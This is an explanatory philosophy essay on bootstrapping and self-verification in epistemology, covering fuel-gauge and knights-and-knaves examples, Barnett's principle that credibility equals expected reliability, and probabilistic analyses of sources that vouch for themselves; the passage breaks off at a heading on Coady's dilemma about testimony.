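Without the dipstick, Roxanne records a match whatever the gauge reads. If the pointer had stood at "½" on the first day, she would have believed the tank was half full and counted that as a success. The probability that she records ten matches is 1 whether the gauge is reliable or gives random readings, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her record doesn't change the odds that the gauge is reliable. Among 2,000 drivers, half with reliable gauges and half with random ones, all will record perfect scores if they bootstrap. If they use dipsticks instead, about 990 of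 the drivers with reliable gauges will record perfect scores, and almost certainly none of the others will.

Roxanne could learn something about the gauge from its readings if she knew more about the tank. If the gauge rose from "¼" to "full" overnight and she knew nobody had added fuel, she would have reason to distrust it. To exclude such clues, Titelbaum supposes that her brother drives the car or puts fuel in it each day before she looks, so she cannot expect any pattern in the readings.

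The calculation for Roxanne assumes that her only evidence is what the gauge read and what she wrote down. A defender of basic knowledge can dispute this. If she is justified in believing that the tank was full on the first day and a quarter full on the second, she has the same information the dipstick would have given her, which has a likelihood ratio of 9.7 million. So anyone who accepts that those beliefs are justified has to explain why she may not use them as evidence.

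### From one reading to a reliable gauge

Barnett sets out the difficulty as an argument:

1. Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full on the first day.
2. If she is, then she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct that day.
3. If she is justified in believing that, then she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days.
4. If she is justified in believing that, then she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.
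5. Therefore, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. Philosophers have tried each of them.

**The gauge was correct today.** Premise 2 rests on *closure*, the principle that if someone is justified in believing one thing, and can tell that another follows from it, she has justification for believing the other. If the tank is full and the gauge reads "full", it follows that the gauge is correct. A stronger principle, *transmission*, says that she can become justified in believing the second thing by inferring it from the first. Cohen's table shows how closure can hold where transmission fails. Plausibly, a table's look justifies someone in believing that it is red only if she already has some reason to think that the lighting is normal. If she has such a reason, she has justification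 for believing that the table is not white and lit by red lights, as closure requires. But she had that justification before she inferred anything from the table's colour, so the inference did not give it to her.

Someone who thinks bootstrapping fails at this step might therefore reject transmission and keep closure. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, takes this route for perception. He distinguishes *entitlement*, which a person can have for a belief without reasons, from justification, which requires reasons she can grasp. People are entitled to beliefs they form by looking, but he thinks this entitlement does not carry over to the conclusion that their experience was accurate.

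This way out is hard to apply to Roxanne, because she has no other evidence about the gauge. If she cannot become justified in believing that today's reading is correct by inferring it from the level of the tank, she has no justification for believing it, and closure fails too. Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* extends the point to a general trilemma about knowledge. Anyone who accepts basic knowledge but rejects easy knowledge has to give up closure. The only alternatives are to accept easy knowledge or become a sceptic.

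Rejecting closure also creates a problem. Roxanne believes that the tank is full, sees that the gauge reads "full", and asks herself whether the gauge is correct. She cannot reasonably say no, and suspending judgement would be nearly as strange. Barnett argues that this leaves only belief. If at least one attitude to a question is always justified, she must be justified in believing that the gauge is correct. The alternative is to say that in some situations every attitude is unjustified, including suspending judgement. James Pryor told Barnett that he would accept this.

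Another way to reject closure, described by Titelbaum, is to make justification relative to the possibilities under consideration. While Roxanne is thinking about the tank, she considers only possibilities in which the gauge and the tank agree, such as a reading of "½" and a half-full tank. When she starts to think about the gauge, she also has to consider possibilities in which they disagree, and she has no evidence against these. This account describes fairly well how her question changes, but it leaves her justified in believing that the tank is full and in believing that the gauge reads "full", but not in believing the conjunction of the two.

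**The gauge made no errors in ten days.** A different objection to premise 3 is that small risks of error add up. A careful author can be justified in believing each statement in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. Similarly, Roxanne might be justified in trusting each reading but not all ten together. Barnett answers that ten readings are too few for the risk to add up to much. If each has a 99.9% chance of being correct, there is a 99% chance that all ten are. The chance of a perfect record falls to about 37% after a thousand readings, but the evidence that the gauge isn't just guessing becomes overwhelming long before that.

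**The gauge is reliable.** A philosopher who rejects premise 4 holds that Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge has a flawless record, but not in generalising from that record. According to Barnett, this is the most natural reading of Jonathan Weisberg's account of bootstrapping, and Hilary Kornblith and Jesper Kallestrup reject a similar premise about knowledge. To show what is odd about the position, Barnett imagines a gauge that is wrong 99.99999% of the time. Someone who read it once a day would need about 19,000 years to have an even chance of seeing one correct reading. If Roxanne believes that today's reading is correct, she can hardly remain undecided about whether her gauge is like that. But the probability of one correct reading from such a gauge is almost the same as the probability of ten correct readings in a row from a guessing gauge. So if she believes that all ten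 readings were correct, she can hardly remain undecided about whether the gauge is guessing.

This leaves the first premise, that Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full, and Barnett concludes that it is false.

### Requiring justification in advance

Barnett's principle is that someone is justified in trusting a source's testimony only if she has prior justification for believing that the source is reliable. "Prior" means that this justification must not depend on the reports she wants to trust, not that it must come earlier in time. Alexander Jackson argues in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* that the problem should be understood in terms of this kind of priority rather than Cohen's requirement that people know their faculties to be reliable.

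On Barnett's view, Roxanne goes wrong as soon as she believes the first reading, and she makes no further mistake after that. He supports the principle by arguing that an unreliable gauge is quite likely to be wrong about the level on any given day. If Roxanne has no reason to think hers is reliable, she has no reason to rule out that it is unreliable and wrong today.

But people can also bootstrap with sources they already have good reason to trust. In a case Barnett adapts from Weisberg, Charles knows that his barometer is right either 95% or 100% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. He treats every reading as certain, counts a hundred successes in a hundred days, and infers that the barometer is perfect. A hundred successes checked against another instrument would have been good evidence for this, since a 95% barometer would achieve them only about 0.6% of the time. But Charles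 would have counted a hundred successes with either kind of barometer. He already had justification for thinking the barometer reliable, so the principle does not explain his mistake. Barnett therefore adopts a stronger principle, which ties a person's confidence in a report to the source's *expected reliability*, the average of its possible degrees of reliability weighted by their probability.

The other objection is that the requirement leads to scepticism when applied to perception. Alston's principle about perceptual beliefs was meant to remove that threat. Altschul adds that the requirement is too intellectually demanding. A small child who sees a red cube knows it is there, although she may be unable to ask whether her experience is accurate.

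A defender of the requirement can answer Altschul that a person can have justification for a belief without being able to produce it. The child might have justification for believing her senses reliable even if she has never considered the matter. But it is then unclear where that justification comes from. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to accept that perception is reliable without any evidence for it. Cohen proposed in 2010 that they can establish its reliability by reasoning alone.

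In Cohen's method, as in a mathematical proof, one supposes something, derives a consequence and concludes that *if* the supposition is true, so is the consequence. Without looking at a card, a woman supposes that it looks red. An object's looking red is a reason to believe that it is red, so within the supposition she infers that the card is red. She then drops the supposition and concludes that if the card looks red, it is red. She could reason the same way about any card, so she has some justification for believing that her colour vision is reliable before she has seen any cards. Cohen accepts that she can then bootstrap with real cards, but he thinks this would give her no additional reason to trust her colour vision.

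Van Cleve objects that the experience of a card's looking red is what justifies her in believing that it is red, and that supposing she has this experience is not the same as having it. He compares her to the atheist geometer raised by one of Descartes' critics. Descartes held that an atheist could be certain of a theorem while he clearly grasped its proof, but not later, when he merely remembered having grasped it. To be certain later, he needed to know that whatever people clearly grasp is true, which Descartes thought he had established by proving that God exists. If Cohen's method worked, the atheist could have established this in a few lines, without proving that God exists, by supposing that he clearly grasped something.

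Cohen's earlier solution (2002) relied on distinguishing "animal" from "reflective" knowledge, roughly knowledge that a person simply has from knowledge that she also has a view about. Peter Markie's *Easy knowledge* (2005) offers alternatives that keep basic knowledge without using that distinction or restricting closure.

Barnett suggests applying the requirement only to external sources, such as gauges and other people, and not to a person's own faculties. On this view, Roxanne needs prior justification for believing her gauge, but the child does not need it for believing her eyes. This avoids scepticism about perception and leaves room for Alston's argument. But it would also make it acceptable for the woman to test her colour vision with a pack of cards. She counts a success whatever colour each card looks, just as Roxanne does whatever her gauge reads, so the likelihood ratio of both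 records is 1. Barnett needs to explain why this makes Roxanne's test worthless but not the woman's.

### Investigations that cannot fail

Titelbaum thinks that this shared feature is what matters. If an investigation cannot count against a claim, he argues, it cannot count in its favour either. He finds the idea in Karl Popper's view that scientists can test a theory only if it is falsifiable, and traces it back as far as Francis Bacon. Probability theory supports it too. Before a test, a person's confidence in a claim H must equal the average of the confidence she would have after each possible result, weighted by how probable she thinks that result is:

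P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

If she is certain that the result will be E, then P(E) is 1 and P(not-E) is 0. The equation reduces to P(H) = P(H | E), so the result cannot change her confidence in H.

Titelbaum states his own version in terms of justification. Someone conducts a *no-lose investigation* of a claim if she is not justified in believing the claim beforehand, knows that she will not end up justified in believing that it is false, and knows that if it is true she will end up justified in believing it. He gives the example of a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. The king orders Giacomo to spend the evening telling stories of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincingly invented if it is false. Giacomo will obey, because the penalty for disobedience is death. The rumour is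 in fact true, and so is every story. If the king is justified in believing each story, he can deduce that the rumour is true. Titelbaum considers this absurd, because the king would have gained justification simply by ordering favourable evidence.

Roxanne can also conduct a no-lose investigation if she understands her situation. Suppose reliabilism is true and she knows it. Before the first reading, she knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so, and if it isn't, its readings will give her no evidence of that. Vogel's Roxanne may not have thought about this, but a theory that lets her bootstrap also allows no-lose investigations.

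Vogel considered this diagnosis in 2000 and rejected it. He pointed out that the process by which a person knows she is conscious can never lead her to conclude that she isn't, and yet nothing seems wrong with it. Titelbaum replies that this is not a no-lose investigation by his definition, because whenever she can investigate whether she is conscious, she is already justified in believing that she is.

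A theory can exclude no-lose investigations by giving up closure, or by granting people justification for trusting perception from the start, as Wright does. Titelbaum also suggests excluding them by holding that people can always tell when they lack justification for a belief. Suppose Roxanne finishes her ten days and can tell that she is not justified in believing the gauge is reliable. She knows that a reliable gauge would have given her this justification, so she can infer that hers is unreliable. But she was supposed to be certain that the investigation would never justify her in believing the gauge is unreliable. To avoid the contradiction, she must end up justified in believing the gauge is reliable, whether it is or not. If she can work this out in advance, she is already justified in believing the gauge is reliable before she starts, so the investigation is not a no-lose one.

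Reliabilists will not want to say that people can always tell when they lack justification, since a person may have no way of knowing that one of her sources is unreliable. Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up either closure or *externalism*, the view that a belief's justification can depend on facts the believer cannot detect. He gives some reason to think these are the only choices, but he does not prove it. He also does not claim to have found everything that is wrong with bootstrapping, since his test identifies theories that allow too much without identifying Roxanne's first mistake.

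### Weisberg's No Feedback rule

In 2010 Weisberg proposed a restriction on inductive reasoning that he called *No Feedback*. It applies when someone draws intermediate conclusions from her evidence and then uses them to argue for a further conclusion. Inference can show what the evidence supports but cannot add to the evidence, so, roughly, her argument fails if the original evidence alone would not have made the further conclusion probable enough.

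Roxanne's original evidence is what the gauge read on ten days. She infers the fuel level on each day from the reading, then infers from the readings and levels together that the gauge is reliable. Her argument fails under No Feedback because the readings alone do not make the gauge's reliability any more probable. Dipstick readings would be new evidence that she had not inferred from the gauge, so the rule does not prevent her from using them. The rule also applies to Charles, because his hundred readings do not favour a perfect barometer over a 95% one until he has used each reading to become certain about the weather.

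In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) agree that Roxanne's reasoning needs some restriction but think that Weisberg's goes too far. Drawing on an older discussion in the philosophy of science, they argue that rejecting all reasoning of this type is a mistake, and that relatively modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism.

Another question is where the rule takes effect. If it blocks only the final generalisation, Roxanne is still justified in believing that the gauge has been right ten times out of ten. Barnett's objection then applies, because Roxanne could hardly believe this and remain undecided about whether the gauge was guessing. Such a rule would also miss Titelbaum's variant, in which Roxanne deduces the gauge's reliability from one reading. Barnett reports that Weisberg, replying to an objection from Roger White, allows that the reasoning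 may fail earlier, at the step to "the gauge was correct today". That would make the rule more general, but Weisberg would have to give up closure.

### Counting bootstrapping as an unreliable method

Kornblith thinks reliabilists can reject bootstrapping by their own standard, for the reason Bondy gave against Alston. People can bootstrap with broken gauges as easily as with working ones, so the method is unreliable.

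Vogel anticipated this reply and raised three objections, which Briesen tries to answer on the reliabilist's behalf. One is that every step of Roxanne's reasoning is reliable, so it is unclear how the whole could be unreliable. Briesen defers to Weisberg's No Feedback rule on this objection, but the example of the 2,000 drivers suggests a simpler answer. Trusting a gauge is a reliable step only if the gauge works. The drivers do not take this into account when they all conclude that their gauges are reliable, and half are wrong.

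Vogel also complained that the verdict depends on how broadly one describes the method, a difficulty that Bondy's objection faces too. Briesen replies that this is the generality problem, which reliabilists have to solve anyway. Suppose a woman looks out of her office window and believes there is a maple tree outside. Her method is reliable if described as recognising maples by their look, but unreliable if described as identifying trees through solid obstacles. Reliabilists need a principled way to choose the description that makes her belief justified, and Briesen thinks they can expect the same principle to make Roxanne's belief unjustified.

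That may be too hopeful. Suppose 99% of the fuel gauges in a country are reliable. Drivers who bootstrap with their gauges will reach a true conclusion 99% of the time, so bootstrapping is a very reliable way for them to form beliefs about their gauges. But their records are worthless as evidence, because each driver would have recorded a perfect score with any gauge. A reliabilist could say that the relevant method is bootstrapping in general, including with tea leaves and broken clocks, but she would need a reason for describing the method widely here and narrowly in the case of the maple tree. She could instead say that the drivers are justified, but their conclusions are true so often because the country's gauges are good, and counting successes adds nothing.

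Vogel's remaining objection was that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic. Briesen agrees only in part. If the sceptic claims that nobody has justified beliefs about the world, a reliabilist can reply, without bootstrapping, that beliefs are justified if they come from reliable processes, whether or not anyone has evidence that they aren't being deceived. But if the sceptic claims that nobody is justified in believing that those beliefs *are* justified, Briesen concedes that reliabilists seem to need a circular argument. He is content to leave that sceptic unanswered, but Alston could not be, because he wanted to show how someone could become justified in believing that perception is reliable.

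### Accepting the result

James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. To avoid scepticism, he accepted that people can gain justification by bootstrapping, and Bergmann accepts this too, with qualifications. Their position preserves closure and transmission, and it doesn't require prior justification for trusting the senses. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, reviews attempts to accept knowledge gained in this way and finds them unsatisfactory. Altschul thinks bootstrapping is obviously irresponsible, and he doesn't see why scepticism would be harder to accept than denying this. Titelbaum could accept bootstrapping if that were necessary to avoid scepticism, but he could not accept no-lose investigations.

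Van Cleve's argument is much stronger for perception than for the gauge. A driver who may not bootstrap need not be a sceptic about her fuel level, because she can check it with a dipstick. Trusting experience without prior justification also does not commit anyone to trusting instruments that way. Van Cleve's 2015 paper describes theories on which certain experiences, such as seeing something red or seeming to remember breakfast, justify beliefs directly. Roxanne sees a pointer beside the word "full". That experience could directly justify her belief that the pointer is there, but she would still need a reason to think that the pointer's position shows how much fuel is in the tank.

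In line with this contrast, McBride suggests that an easy argument seems especially unsatisfactory when the person could have found other evidence for its conclusion. The man with the red table could have looked for a red lamp. Nobody could look for evidence of a deception so complete that no experience would reveal it, so an easy argument against such a deception seems less objectionable. This may explain why philosophers are more tolerant of circular arguments for perception than of Roxanne's, but it does not make those arguments better as evidence. If the manufacturer sealed Roxanne's tank so that no dipstick could reach it, she would have a better excuse for relying on the gauge's readings, but the likelihood ratio of her ten matches would still be 1.

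## Sources that vouch for themselves

Roxanne's fuel gauge shows only the level of the tank, so she had to build its record one reading at a time. With a person, it is quicker to ask whether he is reliable. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island adapted from the logic puzzles of Raymond Smullyan. Each islander is either a knight, who always answers yes-or-no questions correctly, a knave, who always answers them incorrectly, or a fool, who answers at random. Raymond meets an islander, has no idea which kind he is, and asks him whether he is a knight. The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him. This is *self-verification*, which means believing that a source is reliable because it says so.

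Few philosophers would say that Raymond's belief is justified, but his question has one advantage over Roxanne's test because it could have got an unfavourable answer. Roxanne would have recorded a success whatever her gauge read. Only a fool can answer "no" to Raymond, since that answer would be false from a knight, who is always right, and true from a knave, who is always wrong. A "no" would therefore have reduced Raymond's confidence that he had met a knight to zero, so a "yes" has to raise it. The open questions are how far it should rise and how much Raymond should then trust whatever the islander tells him next.

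### Expected reliability

Start with a simpler island that has no knaves. A visitor meets a man who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool, and asks him whether the ferry has left, about which she has no opinion. How confident should she be that his answer will be right? If he is a knight, it certainly will be, and if he is a fool, it will be right half the time:

1/2 × 100% + 1/2 × 50% = 75%

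This average is the man's *expected reliability*. In general, if R is a source's reliability,

ER = Σ P(R = r) × r

where the sum covers every value r that the reliability might have. Nobody on the island is right 75% of the time. The figure describes what the visitor knows about the man, and it will change if she learns more about him.

Suppose he says that the ferry has left. According to Barnett's principle, *Credibility Equals Expected Reliability*, she should now be 3/4 confident that it has. Before he spoke, she was 3/4 confident that his answer would be right, whichever answer he gave. Unless learning his answer gives her a reason to change her mind about whether he is right, she should still be 3/4 confident that he is, and therefore 3/4 confident that the ferry has left.

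The principle therefore applies only to *neutral* reports. A report that p is neutral if the hearer has no reason to think it more or less likely to be true than the opposite report would have been:

P(p | source says p) = P(not-p | source says not-p)

Barnett proves that neutrality can fail in only two ways. One is that the hearer already thinks one answer more probable, as with the witness who reported a white van in a street where nearly all the vans were blue. The other is that the source errs more in one direction, like a medical test that gives more false positives than false negatives. If only the first problem arises, Bayes' theorem supplies the correction, with expected reliability in place of a known reliability:

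posterior odds = prior odds × ER / (1 − ER)

For the man at the ferry, the likelihood ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If the visitor had thought there was only a 10% chance that the ferry had left, the man's report would raise it to 25%.

So she should neither simply believe an unverified source nor ignore it. Ignoring the man would be right only if she knew he was a fool.

### Small gains in confidence

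The requirement that people have prior justification for trusting a source applies to belief, so it does not cover someone who merely leans towards what a source says. Barnett imagines Alice, who visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. She thinks the man in front of her is equally likely to be either. He says that it will rain, and her confidence in rain rises from 50% to, say, 60%. Since he is a knight if what he said is true and a knave if it is false, she also becomes 60% confident that he is a knight. Had he said that it would stay dry, she would have become 60% confident of a dry day and 60% confident that he is a knight. Either statement would have made her more confident that he is a knight, which is bootstrapping on a small scale.

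Barnett's principle rules out her first step. The man's expected reliability is 1/2 × 100% + 1/2 × 0% = 50%, so her confidence in rain should not change.

Any confidence above a source's expected reliability has a similar effect. Suppose the visitor at the ferry asks the man a thousand neutral questions. If he is a knight, all his answers are right, and if he is a fool, about half of them are. Let k be her confidence that he is a knight. To be consistent, her confidence in each answer has to be

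k × 100% + (1 − k) × 50% = (1 + k) / 2

If she is 80% confident in each answer, k must be 60%. But she started with k at 50% and has not checked any answers. k stays at 50% only if she is 75% confident in each answer.

This also explains what went wrong with Charles, whose barometer was equally likely to be right 95% or 100% of the time. Its expected reliability is 97.5%, which is plausibly high enough for him to believe each reading. But Charles treated each reading as certain, which added 2.5 percentage points to his confidence each time, and after a hundred readings he had credited the barometer with a perfect record.

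### What a "yes" is worth

The principle does not settle how much to trust a source's claim to be reliable, because that claim is not neutral. Barnett shows this with Carol, who visits the island of knights and fools. As far as she knows at first, two islanders, A and B, are each equally likely to be a knight or a fool. She asks A whether B is a knight, and he says yes. Then she asks A whether he himself is a knight, and he says yes again.

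She should be 3/4 confident that B is a knight but only 2/3 confident that A is, even though A is equally reliable on both questions. If A is a knight, he is right about both, and if he is a fool, he has an even chance of being right about each.

We can see why by counting cases. Suppose 100 knights and 100 fools answer both questions, and the other islander is a knight for half of each group.

- Asked about someone else, 50 of the knights say "knight", all correctly. So do 50 of the fools, 25 of them correctly. Of the 100 islanders who vouch for someone else, 75 are right.
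- Asked about themselves, all 100 knights say "knight", and so do 50 of the fools. Of the 150 islanders who vouch for themselves, 100 are right.

The fools make 50 mistakes whether they are judging other people or themselves. When they judge others, they call 25 fools knights and 25 knights fools. But the only mistake a fool can make about himself is to call himself a knight, so all 50 of those mistakes are false endorsements. Barnett calls this *selection bias*. It also makes admissions unusually credible, since all 50 islanders who call themselves fools are right, compared with 75 of the 100 who call someone else a fool.

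Bayes' theorem gives the same result. A knight always says he is a knight, and a fool says it half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Even odds that the speaker is a knight become 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3.

Carol has therefore learned something by asking. A's expected reliability is now 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 50%, or 5/6, so her confidence that B is a knight should rise from 3/4 to 5/6. Barnett accepts that a source's claim about itself can justify trusting it more, which bootstrapping never does. But a confidence of 2/3 is hardly enough for Carol to believe that A is a knight.

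Carol can reach this figure without taking A's word for anything. She compares how often knights and fools give the answer he gave, just as someone might infer from a friend's hoarse voice that the friend has a cold. Her premises are what she heard and what she knows about the island, so her argument isn't epistemically circular. Raymond's argument is circular because he believes the islander's answer and draws his conclusion from it.

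Carol's inference depends on knowing how often fools admit to being fools. Barnett assumes that a source is as reliable about itself as about anything else, and deliberately sets aside people's tendency to overrate themselves. Suppose that fools on another island claim to be knights 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" falls to 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, and Carol's confidence rises only from 50% to about 51%. If every fool makes the claim, as every dishonest man does in Reid's example, a "yes" gives her no reason to change her confidence. Outside the puzzles, a hearer needs evidence about how often unreliable sources claim to be reliable, whether the source is a job applicant or an AI system trained to sound dependable.

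### When a source's claim about itself is stronger evidence

Carol had better evidence about B than about A, but this is not always so. Let P be the prior probability that the source is perfect, with 1 − P the probability that it guesses. Its expected reliability is P + (1 − P)/2, or (1 + P)/2. A claim about some unrelated matter, on which the source errs equally in both directions, then has the likelihood ratio

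ER / (1 − ER) = (1 + P) / (1 − P)

while the source's claim to be perfect has a likelihood ratio of 2, whatever P is. The claim about itself is the weaker evidence when

2 < (1 + P) / (1 − P)

2 − 2P < 1 + P

P > 1/3

The table compares the two kinds of claim when both were equally probable before the source made them.

| Prior probability that the source is perfect | Expected reliability | Confidence in the unrelated claim | Confidence that the source is perfect, once it says so |
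|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 55% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/3 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| 2/3 | 83% | 91% | 80% |
| 9/10 | 95% | 99% | 95% |

When a source speaks on an unrelated matter, the likelihood ratio of its word grows without limit as P approaches 1 and shrinks towards 1 as P approaches 0. When a source claims to be perfect, the likelihood ratio does not change with P, because it depends only on how a perfect source and a guessing one would each answer. A source that there is little reason to trust therefore gives better evidence about itself than about other things, although it may still be probably unreliable given that evidence.

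Barnett has this the wrong way round, both in his 2013 draft and in the published article. He considers a source whose reliability is either r or some lower value r − x, and states that its claim to have reliability r is less credible than an equally probable unrelated claim when

P(R = r) < (x + 1 − r) / (x + 1)

For a source that is either perfect or guessing, r is 1 and x is 1/2, so the right-hand side is 1/3. By the inequality, the source's claim about itself would then be weaker when P is *below* 1/3. But in his own example P is 1/2, and Carol's confidence is 2/3 in A's claim about himself and 3/4 in A's claim about B.

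The general case works the same way as the simple one. A source of reliability r truthfully claims to have that reliability with probability r, and a source of reliability r − x falsely claims it with probability 1 − r + x, so the likelihood ratio is r / (1 − r + x). For an unrelated claim, the ratio is ER / (1 − ER), with ER = r − x(1 − P). The first ratio is smaller than the second exactly when P is *greater* than (x + 1 − r) / (x + 1). The article's threshold is therefore correct, but its inequality is reversed.

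For a source known to be either perfect or guessing, selection bias is an advantage when expected reliability is below 2/3. Barnett also writes that it becomes an advantage above 5/6, but that corresponds to P = 2/3, where the table shows the source's claim about itself is clearly the weaker one, at 80% against 91%.

### Sources that are always wrong

Bringing back the knaves makes Raymond's question much less useful. An *anti-reliable* source is systematically wrong, unlike one that guesses. Suppose Raymond thinks the islander equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave. The expected reliability is

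1/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 0% = 50%

A knight truthfully says that he is a knight, a knave falsely says the same, and a fool says it half the time. After a "yes", the probabilities are 2/5 for a knight, 2/5 for a knave and 1/5 for a fool. Raymond is now more confident that he is talking to a knight, but the islander's expected reliability is 2/5 × 100% + 1/5 × 50%, which is still 50%. If the islander then tells him that the ferry has left, Raymond should be no more confident of it than before. A "no" would not have helped either, since it would have identified the islander as a fool, whose expected reliability is also 50%.

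Barnett generalises the result. A hearer's probabilities are *symmetrical* if, for every x, she thinks a reliability of 50% + x as probable as one of 50% − x. If they are, almost nothing favourable that a source says about itself will raise its expected reliability. Suppose a source is equally likely to be 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% or 0% reliable. If it claims to be right more often than not, its expected reliability stays at 50%. If it claims to be perfect, its expected reliability falls to 45%, because a perfect source was improbable and several of the unreliable ones would be likely to make the same claim.

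The exceptions are contrived. In Barnett's example, the same source claims to be "100% or 80% or 0% reliable", and its expected reliability rises to about 63%. A source that is always wrong could not make this claim, because the claim would then be true. Few sources describe themselves this way.

The result also requires the hearer to think a knave as probable as a knight. Suppose Raymond thinks the islander has a 45% chance of being a knight, 45% of being a fool and 10% of being a knave. Expected reliability starts at 67.5%, and a "yes" raises it to about 73%. If he instead gives knights 10% and knaves 45%, a "yes" lowers it from 32.5% to about 27%. In general, a "yes" moves expected reliability further from 50%, because it makes fools less probable and leaves the ratio of knights to knaves unchanged.

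Evidence from elsewhere can change that ratio. Suppose Raymond asks the islander whether the tide is in, then looks at the beach and sees that the answer was correct. The man can't be a knave. If Raymond had not asked the man about himself, the correct answer would make him 2/3 confident that the man was a knight. If he had asked and the man had said "yes", he would be 4/5 confident. The "yes" doesn't change the man's expected reliability on its own, but it raises Raymond's confidence that he is a knight once Raymond has checked one answer independently.

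A hearer with no such evidence also needs some justification for the probabilities she assigns to different kinds of source. In the puzzles, the possible kinds and their probabilities are given. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger or a gauge has no obvious reason to treat "always right" and "guesses" as equally likely, and adding "always wrong" as a third equally likely possibility lowers expected reliability from 75% to 50%. Barnett's principle specifies only how to use these probabilities once she has them.

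### Whether claims about oneself are a special case

Barnett concludes that Raymond, like Roxanne, makes the mistake of trusting a source without prior justification for believing it reliable. Raymond would have been just as mistaken to believe the islander about the weather. On this view, using a source to verify itself involves no additional mistake. Barnett calls his position reductionism about epistemic circularity, which is distinct from reductionism about testimony.

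Barnett's opponents think that people may sometimes trust a source about ordinary matters without prior reason to think it reliable. They have to explain why Raymond may believe what the islander says about the ferry but not what the islander says about his own reliability. They could propose a special rule that no source may give evidence about its own reliability, and the gap between Carol's 2/3 and 3/4 might seem to support it. Barnett replies that selection bias is not a sign of bad circularity, because its size and direction vary with the mix of sources. His reversed inequality does not affect this reply, which depends only on the direction varying. The corrected result also gives him a better argument against the rule, because when P is below 1/3, the rule would make a hearer discard a claim that is better evidence than the source's claims about anything else.

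The island is a less convincing test of whether people may trust strangers in general. Raymond knows that some islanders are knaves and fools, and has no reason to think that most are knights. Philosophers who allow trust without prior justification accept that defeaters can remove the permission to trust, and they could say that Raymond has one. They could then agree with Barnett that Raymond should not believe the islander about anything, and still hold that a tourist may believe a passer-by about the way to the station. To refute them, Barnett has to rely on cases like Roxanne's, in which the person has no evidence either way.

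### DeRose's defence of Descartes

Since a source's claim about itself can carry some weight, Descartes' attempt to vindicate reason by reasoning may not have been as absurd as Reid thought. He used what he called clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists, and hoped the proof would vindicate that same faculty. By his definitions, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, a perception is clear if it is present and accessible to an attentive mind, and distinct if it is also so sharply separated from other perceptions that it contains only what is clear. A simple step in a geometrical proof is a good example.

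Keith DeRose defended Descartes in *Descartes, epistemic principles, epistemic circularity, and scientia* (1992). In a passage that Barnett quotes, DeRose points out that people can use a faculty to learn that it is unreliable. A woman may read, with her own eyes, an optician's report that her eyesight is poor. Descartes might similarly have reasoned his way to the conclusion that his reason was untrustworthy. If he instead found that it was trustworthy, DeRose argues, the result would not be obviously worthless and might have significant value.

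Barnett objects that such evidence is often too weak to justify belief, as it was for Carol. His more serious objection concerns the doubts that Descartes was trying to answer. Descartes feared not only that his reason might be a poor guide to the truth but also that a malevolent demon might have designed it to mislead him. Someone whose reason was anti-reliable would also conclude, wrongly, that it was reliable, so Descartes' result cannot help him rule out the demon. Barnett thinks people have good reasons to believe that their faculties are not anti-reliable, but he denies that the faculties' endorsement of themselves is one of them.

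DeRose's modest claim is partly right. If we conclude by reasoning that reason is reliable, that is some evidence that it doesn't work at random, much as a "yes" was evidence that Raymond's islander was not a fool. Whether this makes reason more trustworthy overall depends on how probable the demon was compared with a truthful God, and Descartes couldn't estimate that without reasoning. Carol could use her own reason, which was not in doubt in the puzzle, to work out what A's answer was worth, but someone who doubts reason itself has nothing comparable to use.

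### One's own faculties and outside sources

This difference between Carol and Descartes matters to Barnett's answer to the sceptic. If Reid was right to treat people's own faculties like a stranger's word, those faculties need prior justification too, and the sceptic will ask where it could come from.

Some philosophers think that people are justified by default in believing that perception is reliable. Others argue that perception's general reliability best explains why perceptual experiences fit together so well. Barnett, who cites a 2005 paper by Vogel for this strategy, notes that it might also work for gauges and other people, but he thinks it is less promising for memory and reasoning. A person cannot tell whether her memories have been coherent in the past without remembering them, and she cannot infer that reasoning is reliable from its good results without reasoning. He adds that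 this may not count against the strategy for perception, since different doubts may need different answers.

Barnett prefers to reject Reid's comparison and require prior justification only for outside sources. On his account of circularity, nothing else is then wrong with using one's own faculties to assess themselves. He places the relevant difference in the kind of source, whereas DeRose had placed it in the procedure, because a self-assessment can give an unfavourable result and bootstrapping cannot. Barnett also thinks that Descartes distinguished faculties from outside sources and relied on the distinction in his reply to scepticism.

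Memory is a hard case for this proposal. Suppose a woman wants to know whether she posted a letter last Tuesday. On Barnett's view, she needs some reason to think her diary accurate if she relies on a note in it, because the diary is an outside source, but she needs no such reason to rely on her memory of posting the letter. Yet in both cases she depends on a record that she made on Tuesday and cannot now compare with the event. Barnett defends the distinction in separate work, including a paper on whether memory is merely testimony from one's former self. If it were, his requirement would apply to memory too, and so to all reasoning too long to hold in mind at once.

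## Whether testimony can be justified without relying on testimony

A driver can meet Barnett's requirement of prior justification for her fuel gauge by lowering a dipstick into the tank. The requirement is harder to meet for testimony in general, because most of what we could check people's statements against also came from other people. David Hume thought experience was enough. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that our confidence in witnesses comes only from having observed that people tell the truth and that facts usually match their reports. Someone who has often found that it was raining when her neighbour said so has the same kind of reason to believe him as she has to expect rain from a dark cloud.

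### Coady's dilemma

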